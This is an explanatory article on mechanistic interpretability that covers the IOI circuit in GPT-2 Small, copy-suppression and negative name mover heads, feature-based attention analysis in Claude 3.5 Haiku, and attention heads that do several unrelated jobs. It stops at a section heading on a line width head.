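# What transformer circuit components do outside the task they were found on

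## Circuits, their components and the tasks on which they are found

A transformer language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the higher the probability that the model assigns to it as the next token. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out which internal computations produce these scores, often one task at a time. They pick a narrow behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right name, and look for a circuit, which is a small subset of the model's components, with the connections between them, that produces the behaviour. They then assign each component a role and often name it after that role.

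The components are attention heads, MLP blocks (multilayer perceptrons, the small feed-forward networks inside each layer) and the individual neurons in those blocks. The same weights run on every token of every text, so a head named for what it does on one kind of sentence also runs on recipes and source code. Its off-task role is what it does on that other text, and its name may describe this role well, partly or hardly at all.

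### The residual stream, heads and neurons

Components affect one another through the residual stream, a vector that the model maintains at each token position. It starts as the token's embedding, a list of numbers that stands for the token (768 of them in GPT-2 Small), and each layer adds to it. As Arora, Wu and colleagues write it in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), the stream after layer i is

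rᵢ = rᵢ₋₁ + aᵢ + mᵢ

where aᵢ is the summed output of the layer's attention heads and mᵢ the output of its MLP block. After the last layer the model converts the stream into logits. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel. It does no processing of its own, and whatever a component adds stays available to every later component unless one of them deletes it. Because the stream is a sum, a researcher can take out one component's term, put something else in its place and let the rest of the model run on. Nearly all circuit research depends on this.

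An attention head moves information between token positions, and Elhage and colleagues split it into two halves. The QK circuit compares the stream at the current position with the stream at each position up to it, and turns the comparisons into weights that sum to one. A head "attends" to the tokens that get most of the weight. The OV circuit determines what the head copies from those tokens and adds to the stream at the current position. (Here "circuit" means half of a single head, not the circuit for a task.) The head's output at position i is the sum over j of Aᵢⱼ W_OV xⱼ, where Aᵢⱼ is the weight that position i places on position j, W_OV is the OV circuit's matrix, and xⱼ is the stream at j. Only W_OV stays the same from text to text, so when a head behaves differently on two texts, the difference comes from where it attends and from what the stream holds there.

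MLP blocks work on one position at a time. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, write a block's output as a sum over its neurons. Each neuron has an input vector k and an output vector v, both fixed once training ends, and it adds

f(x · k) v

to the stream x, where f is a simple nonlinear function. The text therefore sets only a number, and the vector which that number multiplies is always the same. To see what such vectors do to the prediction, Geva and colleagues computed which tokens each one raises most. One GPT-2 neuron favours "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda", "burgers", "bar" and "sushi". Most are less tidy: human annotators could tie 37% of the top tokens in GPT-2 to some concept, against 16% for random vectors.

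### The search, step by step

The standard worked example is from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). They studied GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer OpenAI model with 12 attention heads in each layer, on indirect object identification (IOI). For example, the correct next token after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" is "Mary", the name that has appeared only once. They generated their prompts from 15 templates, filling in common first names, places and objects at random.

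In their search for the circuit, Wang and colleagues measured success by the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 prompts, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 for the right name over the wrong one. The subtraction cancels anything that raises both logits equally, such as whatever makes the model predict a name at all.

Each prompt also needs a corrupted partner, a similar prompt on which the answer changes. Wang and colleagues kept the templates and put in three unrelated names, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to". The prompt is still grammatical, but no name repeats and no single answer is right. Other partners would have exposed other components, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) show in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. Take the prompt "John and Mary went to the store. John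 gave a bottle of milk to", where the answer is "Mary". If the partner changes only the giver, from John to Mary, the answer becomes "John", the first name, so both its identity and its position change. If the partner also starts with "Mary and John", the answer is still "John" but is now the second name, as "Mary" was in the original prompt. A component that tracks only position gives the same output on this partner as on the original, so the search misses it.

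The researcher then intervenes with activation patching. They run the model on the corrupted prompt and save the components' outputs, then run it on the clean prompt while overwriting one component's output with the saved one. If the logit difference falls, the component carried something the answer depended on. Copying in the opposite direction, from clean to corrupted, tests whether the component is enough to restore the answer. The two tests can disagree when either of two heads would suffice, because replacing only one changes nothing and so neither looks necessary. Wang and colleagues mostly used a narrower version, path patching, which sends the replaced output only to chosen later components and holds the other heads at their original values. This separates heads that directly raise the logit of "Mary" from heads that act through another head.

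Replacing a component's output in order to see what changes is ablation, and the result depends on the replacement.

- **Zero ablation** sets the output to zero. Later components may rely on a component's average output as a constant offset, however, so zero can put the model into a state that it never reaches on real text. Wang and colleagues found the results noisy.
- **Mean ablation** inserts the component's average output over some set of prompts.
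- **Corrupted-prompt ablation**, or resample ablation, inserts the output from a different prompt, as in the patching procedure above.

Mean ablation and corrupted-prompt ablation delete only the information that varies across the chosen prompts, as *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains. If a researcher averages a head's output over the three-name prompts, the average still shows that the head is outputting a name, but not which name. The two methods can give different results in a nonlinear model, because mean ablation inserts one averaged activation, whereas resampling, as *The Hydra Effect* (2023) recommends it, tries many replacement activations and averages their effects.

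Patching costs a run of the model for every component. That is bearable for the 144 heads of GPT-2 Small and much less so for its 36,864 neurons. An attribution score estimates the effect of patching for all of them at once:

attribution score = (clean activation − corrupted activation) × gradient of the measure

The gradient is the rate at which the logit difference would change if the component's activation changed slightly. Multiplying it by the actual change in activation gives a linear estimate of the effect of the full swap. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, scored every connection in a model this way with two forward passes and one backward pass. The estimates are rough, and on a task of completing Python docstrings they correlated only weakly with the results of real patching (R² = 0.27). Even so, on two tasks out of three,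 ranking connections by these scores recovered the circuits that people had mapped by hand better than a slower patching-based search did.

Later methods refine the gradient, for instance by averaging it over several points between the corrupted and the clean activation, but different methods still find different circuits for the same task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, ran two refined methods on six tasks and five models. For the same task, the two methods' circuits shared on average only 23% of their combined heads and MLP blocks. A high attribution score is best treated as a reason to test the component by ablating it.

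The last step is to set a cut-off and keep the components that score above it. Li and Subramani kept between 1% and 30% of components on each prompt, and in their main analysis counted a component as part of the task's circuit if it was kept on at least half of 1,000 prompts. Arora and colleagues kept the highest-scoring MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B on subject-verb agreement, where the correct verb is "are" after "The parents" and "is" after the corrupted prompt "The parent". About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce almost the whole logit difference when the other neurons were mean-ablated. Researchers usually check that the search has found enough components by ablating everything outside the circuit in this way.

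Finally, the researcher looks at where each surviving head attends on the task prompts and what it adds to the residual stream, and gives the head a name.

### The IOI circuit

Wang and colleagues identified 26 heads in seven classes. Each head's name gives its layer and number, counting from zero, so 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9.

The chain begins at the second "John". Duplicate-token heads, such as 3.0, attend from there to the first "John" and write a signal into the stream that the token has occurred before, and where. Induction heads add to the same signal by finding an earlier copy of the current token and attending to the token after it, relying on earlier heads that attend to the previous token. At the end of the prompt, four inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10) attend back to the second "John" and move the signal to the final position. There it feeds into the QK circuits of the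 three name movers (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) and lowers their attention to "John". This leaves "Mary", which receives 0.59 of the name movers' attention on average and which their OV circuits copy to the output.

Some links in this chain have quite detailed support. To test whether the inhibition heads pass on which name to avoid or which position to avoid, Wang and colleagues patched in the heads' outputs from prompts in which one or both kinds of information were wrong. The logit difference was close to 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name, where each variable is 1 if the information is the original and −1 if it is reversed, so position had more than twice the effect of name. For the name movers, they passed the stream at a name token through each head's OV circuit and checked whether the same name was among the five highest resulting logits. It was in more than 95% of cases, compared with less than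 20% for an average head.

Two more heads, 10.7 and 11.10, work against the right answer. These negative name movers attend to names as the name movers do, but they lower the logit of whatever they attend to, and patching them increases the logit difference. Wang and colleagues guessed that they hedge the prediction to limit the penalty for confident mistakes, but this guess was based on IOI prompts, with little evidence about ordinary text. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, found the same overall chain in the larger GPT-2 Medium, but there the negative head, 19.1, attends to the second mention of the subject. It therefore helps the model answer correctly, because it lowers the wrong name's logit, and it was the most important head in their patching results.

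The 26 heads keep 87% of the original logit difference when every other head is mean-ablated. The explanation is still incomplete. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers together, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads, which they named backup name movers, took over the copying, an instance of self-repair. They also left the MLP blocks running throughout, and the model cannot do the task if all the MLP blocks after the first are ablated.

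### Polysemantic components and superposition

A component is polysemantic if it does several unrelated jobs, or responds to several unrelated things, in different contexts. The best-known example is a neuron in an image model that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

Superposition is a way of representing more concepts than there are dimensions. The network gives each concept a direction nearly at right angles to the others, so concepts share components and interfere a little. The interference does little harm if the concepts rarely occur together. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, produced superposition in small networks that had to store five features in two dimensions. The networks kept only the two most important features when all five were usually active, but stored more, with some interference, when most were usually absent.

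Superposition would explain why components are polysemantic, but this explanation is disputed. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Nick Cammarata, 2026) attributes the mixed neurons of that early image model mostly to flaws in its architecture. In language models, single neurons often fire on several unrelated inputs, but *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts to the stream at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.

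GPT-2 Small runs the heads in the IOI circuit on every text it processes, and very little of that text resembles the prompts, built from 15 templates, that were used to find the circuit. Those prompts can't show what the heads do elsewhere, because patching results are evidence only about the prompts used, as Heimersheim and Nanda point out. An appendix by Wang and colleagues gives an early hint. On strings of random tokens repeated twice, with no names to track and no grammar, most of the name movers still wrote in the direction of the correct next token.

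## Attention heads whose task role is one case of a more general operation

On the IOI prompts, heads 10.7 and 11.10 fit their label of negative name movers. When Wang and colleagues passed names through the two heads' OV circuits, the name was among the five tokens lowered most in 98% of cases, compared with 12% for an average head. On ordinary text, the same heads carry out a broader operation that isn't specific to names, which explains why training would produce heads that suppress the correct name. Researchers have since made similar arguments about heads in larger models, but the strength of their evidence varies considerably.

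### Copy suppression in GPT-2 Small

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Copy Suppression*, studied head 10.7, which they write as L10H7 (11.10 becomes L11H10). They describe its main operation in three steps:

1. Components in earlier layers predict a token that has already occurred in the text.
2. L10H7 attends back to that earlier occurrence.
3. L10H7 adds a vector to the residual stream that lowers the token's logit.

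After "All's fair in love and", for example, the earlier layers predict "love". L10H7 attends to the "love" already in the sentence and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war".

To measure how often this happens, McDougall and colleagues used OpenWebText, an open replication of GPT-2's training data. They sampled from the 5% of predictions that L10H7 affected most, which accounted for half of the head's total reduction in loss (the penalty for giving the actual next token a low probability). They counted a prediction as copy suppression if a token from the context was among the ten most likely predictions just before L10H7, was one of the two tokens the head attended to most, and was among the ten it lowered most. All three conditions held for 80% of the sample. In one example, a text about a university in Beijing, the model was about to repeat "Beijing" where the next word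 was "Northeastern".

The weights are consistent with this picture. For each token in the vocabulary, McDougall and colleagues calculated how L10H7's OV circuit would change the logits if the head attended only to that token and the stream at that position held only the token's identity. For 84.7% of tokens, the attended token was among the ten whose logits the head would lower most. Many of the exceptions are function words such as "of", "the" and "their".

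To test the QK circuit, they needed a stand-in for a stream in which the model is already predicting some token. They used the token's unembedding vector, the direction in the stream that raises its logit at the end. With this vector at the current position, they compared the attention scores of every token in the vocabulary, and the predicted token itself scored highest in 95.7% of cases. However, GPT-2 Small uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to compute their logits, so a head that only looks for earlier copies of the current token could give a similar result. To check this, they built the query from the current token's own representation instead, and the match became much weaker. L10H7 therefore responds much more to the token the model is about to output than to the one it has just read.

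The head also suppresses near-copies of the token it attends to. McDougall and colleagues collected cases in OpenWebText where L10H7 put more than 10% of its attention on one token. In 42% of these cases, the attended token was among the ten tokens the head suppressed most, but another token was suppressed even more. Nine times out of ten, that token was a near-copy, such as the singular of a plural or the same word with a capital letter. In a text on America's private prisons, for example, the head attends to "prisons" and suppresses "prison" most.

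### What the 76.9% measures

All this shows that L10H7 suppresses copies. It doesn't show that the head does little else. McDougall and colleagues therefore built an ablation that deletes everything the head does except copy suppression, in two parts:

- **The QK part** keeps the head's output only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model is predicting most strongly at the current position. It replaces the output from all other tokens with an average.
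- **The OV part** keeps, from each remaining token, only the component of the output that lowers that token's own logit.

They then measured how far the model's predictions moved from normal, using KL divergence, a measure of the distance between two probability distributions that is zero when they are identical. The comparison was with mean-ablating the head's whole direct effect on the logits:

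effect explained = 1 − D(only copy suppression kept) / D(head ablated)

Averaging each D over OpenWebText gave a result of 76.9%. This means that reducing L10H7 to copy suppression moved the predictions about 23% as far from normal as removing the head's direct effect did. The 76.9% is not a share of texts or of the times the head is active. For the 1% of predictions that ablating the head affected most, the figure was 88.1%.

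This test is lenient in one respect, because the ablation keeps the attention weights that L10H7 actually produced for the tokens that survive the QK filter. It therefore doesn't test whether the rule predicts how strongly the head attends to each of those tokens. McDougall and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot explain precisely when the head suppresses a copy, or how strongly. An earlier version of the paper, by McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), describes a harder test, in which they left the OV circuit unchanged and recomputed the attention using only the directions of the predicted tokens. This recovered 25% of the effect, and 61% once they included related words and fitted two extra numbers for every token in the vocabulary.

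They examined the 57 worst failures out of 6,000 cases, and in 39 of them the head attended most to a capitalized word. They took this to mean that their test had missed some copy suppression, not that the head was doing a different job. That seems plausible, but it also means that something besides the predicted token's direction affects where the head attends, and they could not identify it.

The percentage also depends on the measure. Copy suppression explains 82% of L10H7's net effect on the loss, but only 45% if one adds up the size of the change on each token, ignoring its sign. (The head raises the loss almost as often as it lowers it, as do most other heads in the last three layers.) L10H7 scored higher on the full test than any other late head, but the QK and OV restrictions also preserved more than half the effect of many heads that nobody regards as copy suppressors. A score of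 76.9% is impressive for a description that covers all of a model's training text, but less so than if unrelated heads had scored near zero.

### Why the IOI role makes sense

Before L10H7 runs, two of the three name movers, 9.6 and 9.9, have copied "Mary" into the prediction. "Mary" is also in the prompt, so both conditions for copy suppression hold. L10H7 attends to "Mary" and lowers its logit, though not by enough to change the answer, and it can do this without information about who gave what to whom.

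McDougall and colleagues checked this dependence by replacing what the negative heads receive from the name movers with the corresponding output from a prompt containing three unrelated names. Normally, both heads attend more to "Mary" than to the first "John". After the replacement, this attention gap was 0.08 for L10H7 and 0.0006 for L11H10.

The general rule also explains why the head seems to work against the task. Suppressing a copied token helps only when that token is wrong. In "All's fair in love and war", the copied token would be wrong, so the head helps. In IOI the copied token is the answer, so the head does harm, and a researcher who looked only at IOI prompts would miss the cases where it helps.

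A second odd behaviour, anti-induction, fits the same rule. When a sequence of random tokens repeats, an induction head makes the token that followed last time more likely. Earlier researchers had found "anti-induction" heads that make it less likely. McDougall and colleagues scored heads from several families of models on both anti-induction and suppression of the correct name in IOI. Among heads with positive scores on both, the two scores were strongly correlated, and L10H7 scored highest on both in GPT-2 Small. A rule about names could not produce this result, because the anti-induction test uses random tokens.

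Wang and colleagues guessed that negative heads hedge the model's predictions, and there is some evidence for this. L10H7 makes the predictions less concentrated and reduces overconfidence, while most other heads do the opposite. McDougall and colleagues warn that this may be a side effect. They also theorize that earlier heads learn to repeat words too readily, because a word that has occurred once is more likely to occur again, and that negative heads form to correct them. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) is consistent with this theory. In three models with between 160 million and 1 billion parameters, it found that the models learned to suppress a repeated name later in training than they learned to copy. However, the paper chose its heads for their effect on prompts about names, so they might follow a narrower rule than L10H7 does.

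It is unclear how far the account extends to larger models. McDougall and colleagues found heads that suppress copies in Llama-2 at 7 and 13 billion parameters, but with much smaller effects. Some suppressed copies on ordinary text but not on repeated random tokens, so a head can show one of these behaviours without the other, although L10H7 shows both. On IOI, the Llama-2 heads did not divide into positive and negative ones.

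### Heads that seemed to favour facts

*Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) gave L10H7 and L11H10 another task role, as factual recall heads. The paper studied prompts that contradict what a model has learned, such as "Redefine: The official language of Australia is Indonesian. The official language of Australia is". The model can repeat "Indonesian" or answer "English". In GPT-2, these two heads did the most to favour the true answer.

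Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025) largely reproduced the experiments in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*. Unmodified, GPT-2 gave the true answer to 412 of 10,000 prompts. Multiplying the two heads' attention to the false answer by five raised this to 5,032, and multiplying it by ten raised it to 5,274. The same increases for random heads in the same layers had no comparable effect.

Two explanations fit these numbers. The heads might suppress statements that conflict with the model's knowledge, or they might suppress any answer that the model is about to copy from the prompt. The original prompts can't distinguish the two, because the statement to be copied is always false. Campregher and colleagues therefore put the true answer into the first sentence, as in "The official language of Australia is English. The official language of Australia is". Strengthening the heads should have little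 effect here if they target only falsehoods, but the model's accuracy fell below 90% with five times the attention and below 70% with ten times. This shows that the heads suppress true answers too, as expected under copy suppression. The larger model Pythia-6.9B also fell below 70% at ten times, and most of its wrong answers were "the" or "also".

The two heads do not seem to supply the facts either. In 62% of the GPT-2 prompts, the subject contains the true answer, as "Apple Watch" contains the name of its maker. With ten times the attention, GPT-2 gave the true answer on 71% of these prompts but on only 23% of the others, where it often gave neither the true answer nor the false one. On many prompts, once the heads have suppressed the false answer, GPT-2 seems to copy the true one from the subject.

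Campregher and colleagues also found that the heads' contributions vary with the subject matter, which is harder to explain with a fully general rule. In GPT-2 only the size of the contributions varies. Some of this variation is expected, since a head that suppresses predicted copies should do more where the earlier layers copy more strongly. In Pythia-6.9B, however, one head favours the false answer when the answer is a place and the true answer when it is a language. A difference in copying strength could hardly reverse which answer the head favours, so "general copy suppression" describes the two GPT-2 heads better than it describes every head that takes part in this competition.

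### The answer selection head in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Researchers could write the rule for L10H7 in terms of tokens. Heads in the middle layers of larger models often respond to things that no single token shows, so researchers usually describe those heads in terms of features. A feature here is a direction in the residual stream that is active on some recognizable kind of content. A separately trained network finds the features and expresses the stream at each position as a sum of the few that are active there.

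Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, used features to explain where a head attends. The attention score between two positions is xᵀ W_QK y, where x is the stream at the position that attends (the query side), y is the stream at the position that receives attention (the key side), and W_QK is the matrix of the QK circuit. If x is a sum of features fₘ with strengths aₘ, and y a sum of features gₙ with strengths bₙ, the score becomes a sum over pairs:

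score = Σₘ Σₙ aₘ bₙ (fₘᵀ W_QK gₙ) + terms for what the features miss

The largest terms show which pairs of features account for the attention.

Kamath and colleagues applied this to Claude 3.5 Haiku on a multiple-choice question about the year in which the Second World War ended. A small group of heads attends from the end of the prompt to the text of the right option, "1945", and copies its letter. On the key side, the attention score comes mostly from "correct answer" features. On the query side, it comes from a general bias towards correct answers and from features that are active when the model has to answer a multiple-choice question. To test whether the "correct answer" features steer the model's choice, Kamath and colleagues suppressed them on the right option and added them to a wrong one. They regarded the intervention as confirming the mechanism, but noted that they had labelled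 the heads by their role on this prompt and did not expect them to play only that role elsewhere. The mechanism may not be universal, as a LessWrong post, *correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice*, argues against it for the Llama 3 models.

In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) returned to one of these heads, the answer selection head, and looked at the text on which it is most active. None of the top examples was a multiple-choice question. Such questions are a tiny part of the training data, so a head used only for them would be surprising.

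The examples included a dialogue between two speakers and code for classifying the sentiment of a text. In every example Luger and colleagues analysed, the OV circuit copied content stored at the attended position. The QK circuit paired features for content that the model has marked as relevant with features for being about to produce that content. In a multiple-choice question the mark is "correct answer", and in the other examples different features mark the relevant content. Luger and colleagues describe the head's broader role as helping the model repeat earlier context by identifying which entity is about to come up.

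They were not sure that this is one job. The sets of features did not overlap between examples, and the query feature for multiple choice never occurred together with the key feature for sentiment. The head could therefore contain many separate mechanisms that look alike.

Luger and colleagues used virtual weights, which show how a head's matrices would treat a pair of features even if the two never occur in the same text. They passed the "correct answer" feature through the head's key matrix and found that the features landing closest to it marked other kinds of relevant content. These features are nearly orthogonal in the residual stream, but the key matrix maps them close together. The result was the same on the query side. For contrast, Luger and colleagues ran the same check on a head that computes line widths and also links the two halves of years such as 1776, which the tokenizer splits.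 The features that landed closest to a year feature were all about years.

The attention score depends on a key-side feature only through the vector the key matrix maps it to. If that matrix maps two features to almost the same direction, a query that attends to one will attend to the other, even if the two never appear together in training text. Similar virtual weights are therefore better evidence for a shared mechanism than a resemblance between examples.

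Even so, Luger and colleagues call it only their "best guess" that the head has a single job. They had looked at a handful of examples without surveying the head systematically, and they had no description of its behaviour precise enough to check against new text.

### Fuzzy induction

The induction heads in the IOI circuit match the current token to an earlier copy of the same token. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) restates induction in terms of features. The QK circuit matches "the current token is X" with "the previous token was X", and the OV circuit turns whatever is at the attended position into a prediction of the same thing. In this version, X could also be a sound or a meaning, and the head would then perform what researchers call fuzzy induction.

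Luger and colleagues found a head of this kind in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In a poem where one line ends in "dream" and a later one in "gleam", the head attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". "Gleam" has not occurred before, so a literal induction head would have no earlier copy to match. The main query-side feature represents an "ea" sound at the end of a line, and the main key-side feature represents a line break after an "ee" sound. The OV circuit then copies the line break just as a literal induction head would, so only the matching is fuzzy.

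Other fuzzy induction heads match words across languages, opposites, the first items of two lists, or kinship terms such as "aunt" and "uncle". Researchers usually find induction heads by measuring how much each head attends to the token after an earlier copy of the current one. This works well in early layers, where induction is often literal. But it doesn't count matches based on sound or meaning, so relying on it would lead researchers to underestimate how general fuzzy heads are.

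A head can also match on more than one thing at once. Kamath and colleagues gave Haiku a text that mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and later breaks off after "Aunt Mary", which the model completes with "Sue". In the heads responsible, a feature for "Mary" paired with a feature for the token after "Mary", and a feature for the name of an aunt or uncle paired with itself. The cross-pairs, such as "Mary" with the name of an aunt or uncle, contributed little. Both matches count as induction, but they are largely independent in the QK circuit.

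### One rule or many instances

Cross-pairs suggest a general test for whether a head applies one rule or does several jobs that share a template. Suppose a head attends to key feature k₁ when query feature q₁ is active, and to k₂ when q₂ is active. If the head does two separate jobs, the cross-pairs (q₁ with k₂ and q₂ with k₁) should score low. If it applies one rule that treats the two situations alike, they should score high as well. The virtual weights of the answer selection head suggest high cross-pair scores, while the "Aunt Mary" example suggests two separate matches.

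L10H7 shows that low mixed scores do not settle whether a head has one job or many. The head attends to "love" and ignores "Beijing" when the model is predicting "love", and does the reverse when the model is predicting "Beijing". Almost every mixed pair in the vocabulary scores low, yet the head does not have tens of thousands of jobs, because one rule covers all these cases: attend to the token that the model is predicting. This counts as a single rule because it also predicts how the head will treat tokens that no one has examined yet. By contrast, a researcher who knew how the line width head treats years could not predict how it treats line breaks.

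The rule must also be specific enough that it could turn out to be wrong. "Attends to the predicted token and lowers its logit" specifies both the token and the direction of the change in advance, and a fifth of the sampled cases did not fit it. "Attends to relevant content and copies it" is much harder to disprove, because a researcher can usually find some way in which the content was relevant, and most heads that copy anything would fit the description. Fitting a rule this vague is therefore no evidence that the head has one job.

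Luger and colleagues recognize the difficulty and write that, with a precise description in words, they could check every example against it, perhaps using a language model as the grader. For the answer selection head, such a description would have to identify the marked content without referring to where the head attends, and name some content that the head should ignore. An intervention could then test the description. If the head treats all marks alike, adding the sentiment example's mark to a wrong option in a multiple-choice question should draw the head's attention to that option, much as Kamath and colleagues tried to do with "correct answer".

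A specific rule that passes a demanding test can still leave out much of what a head does. Luger and colleagues studied another Haiku head that attends to the odd one out among places. They wrote 185 sentences that each list five cities as belonging to one country, although one city is foreign. In 98% of them, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any other. But in the ordinary text on which the head is most active, some examples had nothing to do with places, and others linked places in the same region with no odd one out. They concluded that they had isolated only part of what the head does with places.

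Better tools for decomposing QK circuits may help. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) splits the space in which a head compares queries with keys into a few interpretable, low-dimensional parts. If the multiple-choice and sentiment examples relied on the same part, that would be evidence for a single rule. But counting parts can mislead. Luger and colleagues point out that several existing methods for decomposing attention layers allow each part to write in only one direction, so they divide copying induction into many parts, even though it may be better understood as one behaviour.

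## Attention heads that do several unrelated jobs

Copy suppression describes most of what L10H7 does, but for many heads nobody has found a rule that covers as much. This is only weak evidence that those heads do several unrelated jobs, because someone might still find a better description. Researchers do have good evidence that a few heads do different things in different contexts. The four best-described cases come from four different models, and the evidence differs from case to case.

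### Head 1.4 in a four-layer model

Heimersheim and Janiak (2023), in *A circuit for Python docstrings in a 4-layer attention-only transformer*, studied a small model with no MLP blocks, trained on ordinary text and Python code. The task was to predict the next argument name in a docstring, the text that documents a Python function. Suppose a function takes the arguments "load, size, files, last", and its docstring lists them in order on lines that begin with ":param". After the lines for "load" and "size", the model should follow the next ":param" with "files". It predicts the correct name about 75% of the time.

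Head 1.4 appears in the circuit twice. At the comma after "size" in the function's definition, it attends to "size", as a previous-token head would. At the last ":param" of the docstring, it attends to the "size" that followed the previous ":param", as an induction head would. Later heads combine the two results to determine that "files" comes after "size".

In "load, size,", the token "size" comes both after the first comma and before the second, so an induction head and a previous-token head would both attend to it from the second comma. Attention to "size" is therefore not yet evidence of two jobs. To tell the two behaviors apart, Heimersheim and Janiak wrote short prompts made of a special token, three different words and the special token again. At the end of such a prompt, an induction head should attend to the first word and a previous-token head to the third. When the special token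 was "param", head 1.4 behaved like an induction head. When it was a comma, the head attended mostly to the comma itself and the few tokens before it. When it was an ordinary word, such as "lemon" or "oil", the head usually attended only to the start-of-text token, which they took to mean that it was inactive.

The current token does not fully determine the head's behaviour. If an equals sign came just before the final comma, the head acted like an induction head again. Heimersheim and Janiak believe this helps with default values. In "size=None, files", the token before the comma is "None", and only the induction pattern leads back to the name "size".

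That suggests the head finds the most recent argument name by whichever route works, but this description doesn't fit its behaviour on other code. At the start of an indented line, for example, the head often attends to an earlier line break with deeper indentation, where there is no argument name. The model depends on this behaviour. On 50 prompts that relied on it, forcing the head to attend only to the start-of-text token at that one position cut the model's accuracy from 100% to 4%. The same intervention cut accuracy from 93% to 25% on 120 induction prompts, and from 100% to 80% on 50 prompts where the head attends to the immediately preceding tokens.

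### The successor head in Pythia-1.4B

Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, looked for heads that turn an item in a sequence into the next one, such as "Monday" into "Tuesday" or "1" into "2". They tested each head's OV circuit on numbers, days, months, letters and similar sequences. For every token, they calculated which member of the same sequence the head would raise most if it attended only to that token. They called a head a successor head if the answer was the next item for more than half of the tokens. In Pythia-1.4B, head L12H0 had the highest score, eight times that of the next head.

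L12H0 also acts as a successor head on real text that calls for counting. Gould and colleagues collected 64 passages with numbered lists or numbered references, and on every one L12H0 contributed more to the correct number than any other head. These passages alone would give no reason to doubt that L12H0 is simply a successor head.

They then ran the model on 128 random excerpts from the Pile, a large collection of text and code. At each position they mean-ablated the head's direct contribution to the logits, and they kept the cases where this made the prediction worse. They sorted these cases by where the head attended and which token came next:

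- **Succession:** the next token is the successor of one of the five tokens the head attended to most.
- **Acronyms:** the next token is an acronym whose last letter is the first letter of the most attended token. After "You are using Microsoft Test Manager (", for example, the next token is "MT".
- **Copying:** the next token has already occurred and is one of the five most attended.
- **Greater-than:** the next token comes later in a sequence than one of the five most attended, but is not its successor, such as "third" when the head attends to "first".

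Succession accounted for 38.2% of the head's reduction in loss. Acronyms, copying and greater-than together accounted for about a third, and the remaining 28.7% fell into none of these four categories.

These shares depend on which of the head's effects one measures. The direct effect is what the head's output does to the logits without passing through any later component. The indirect effect is what it does only through later components, and the total effect includes both. When Gould and colleagues repeated the analysis with resample ablation, they found these shares of the saved loss:

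| Effect of L12H0 | Succession | Acronyms | Greater-than | Copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 33% | 11% | 10% | 11% |
| Indirect | 5.8% | 2.7% | 11% | 8% |
| Total | 30% | 6.5% | 11% | 6.2% |

Succession is the largest category in the head's direct effect on the prediction, but greater-than and copying are both larger in its indirect effect, which passes through later components. The head's name therefore describes its direct effect much better than its indirect effect.

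Of the four categories, greater-than may be a side effect of how the head computes succession, because the head's OV circuit raises the logits of later items in a sequence more than earlier ones, even when the later items are not the successor. Acronyms are harder to explain this way, because "Test" belongs to no sequence. Gould and colleagues considered succession and acronyms the clearest pair of distinct behaviours that anyone had found in one component of a large language model.

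They were also surprised that one head has both behaviours, since both can apply at the same point and could then interfere. For example, a text that mentions "the First Limited Corporation" could continue with "Second" or "FLC".

### Head 10.2 in GPT-2 Small

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, came to head 10.2 without starting from a task. For each layer of GPT-2 Small, they joined the outputs of all 12 heads into one long vector and trained a sparse autoencoder, a type of network that finds features, on it. Every feature direction dᵢ then has one slice for each head, and the length of a slice indicates how strongly that head writes the feature:

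share of head k in feature i = ‖dᵢₖ‖ / Σⱼ ‖dᵢⱼ‖

Sorting the features by this share lists what each head mainly writes. The top features for head 10.2 were of two very different kinds. Some copy a digit from earlier in the text, such as the repeated "8" in "Image 2/8 ... Image 5/8". Others predict base64 strings, which look like random letters and digits and appear at the end of many web addresses, for example after "pic.twitter.com/".

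An autoencoder can learn misleading features, so Kissane and colleagues checked the result without one. They wrote a synthetic dataset for each task and ablated the heads of layer 10 one at a time. On both datasets, ablating head 10.2 increased the loss more than ablating any other head in the layer.

This shows that the head matters for both tasks, but not that it does two jobs. L10H7, for example, matters for both names and repeated random tokens, and one rule explains both. A single rule is less likely for 10.2 because it writes different things in the two cases. When it copies a digit, it raises a particular digit already in the text. At the end of a web address, it raises tokens that would be plausible in one, whether or not they have occurred before, so a rule about copying would cover only the digits.

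### The line width head in Claude 3.5 Haiku

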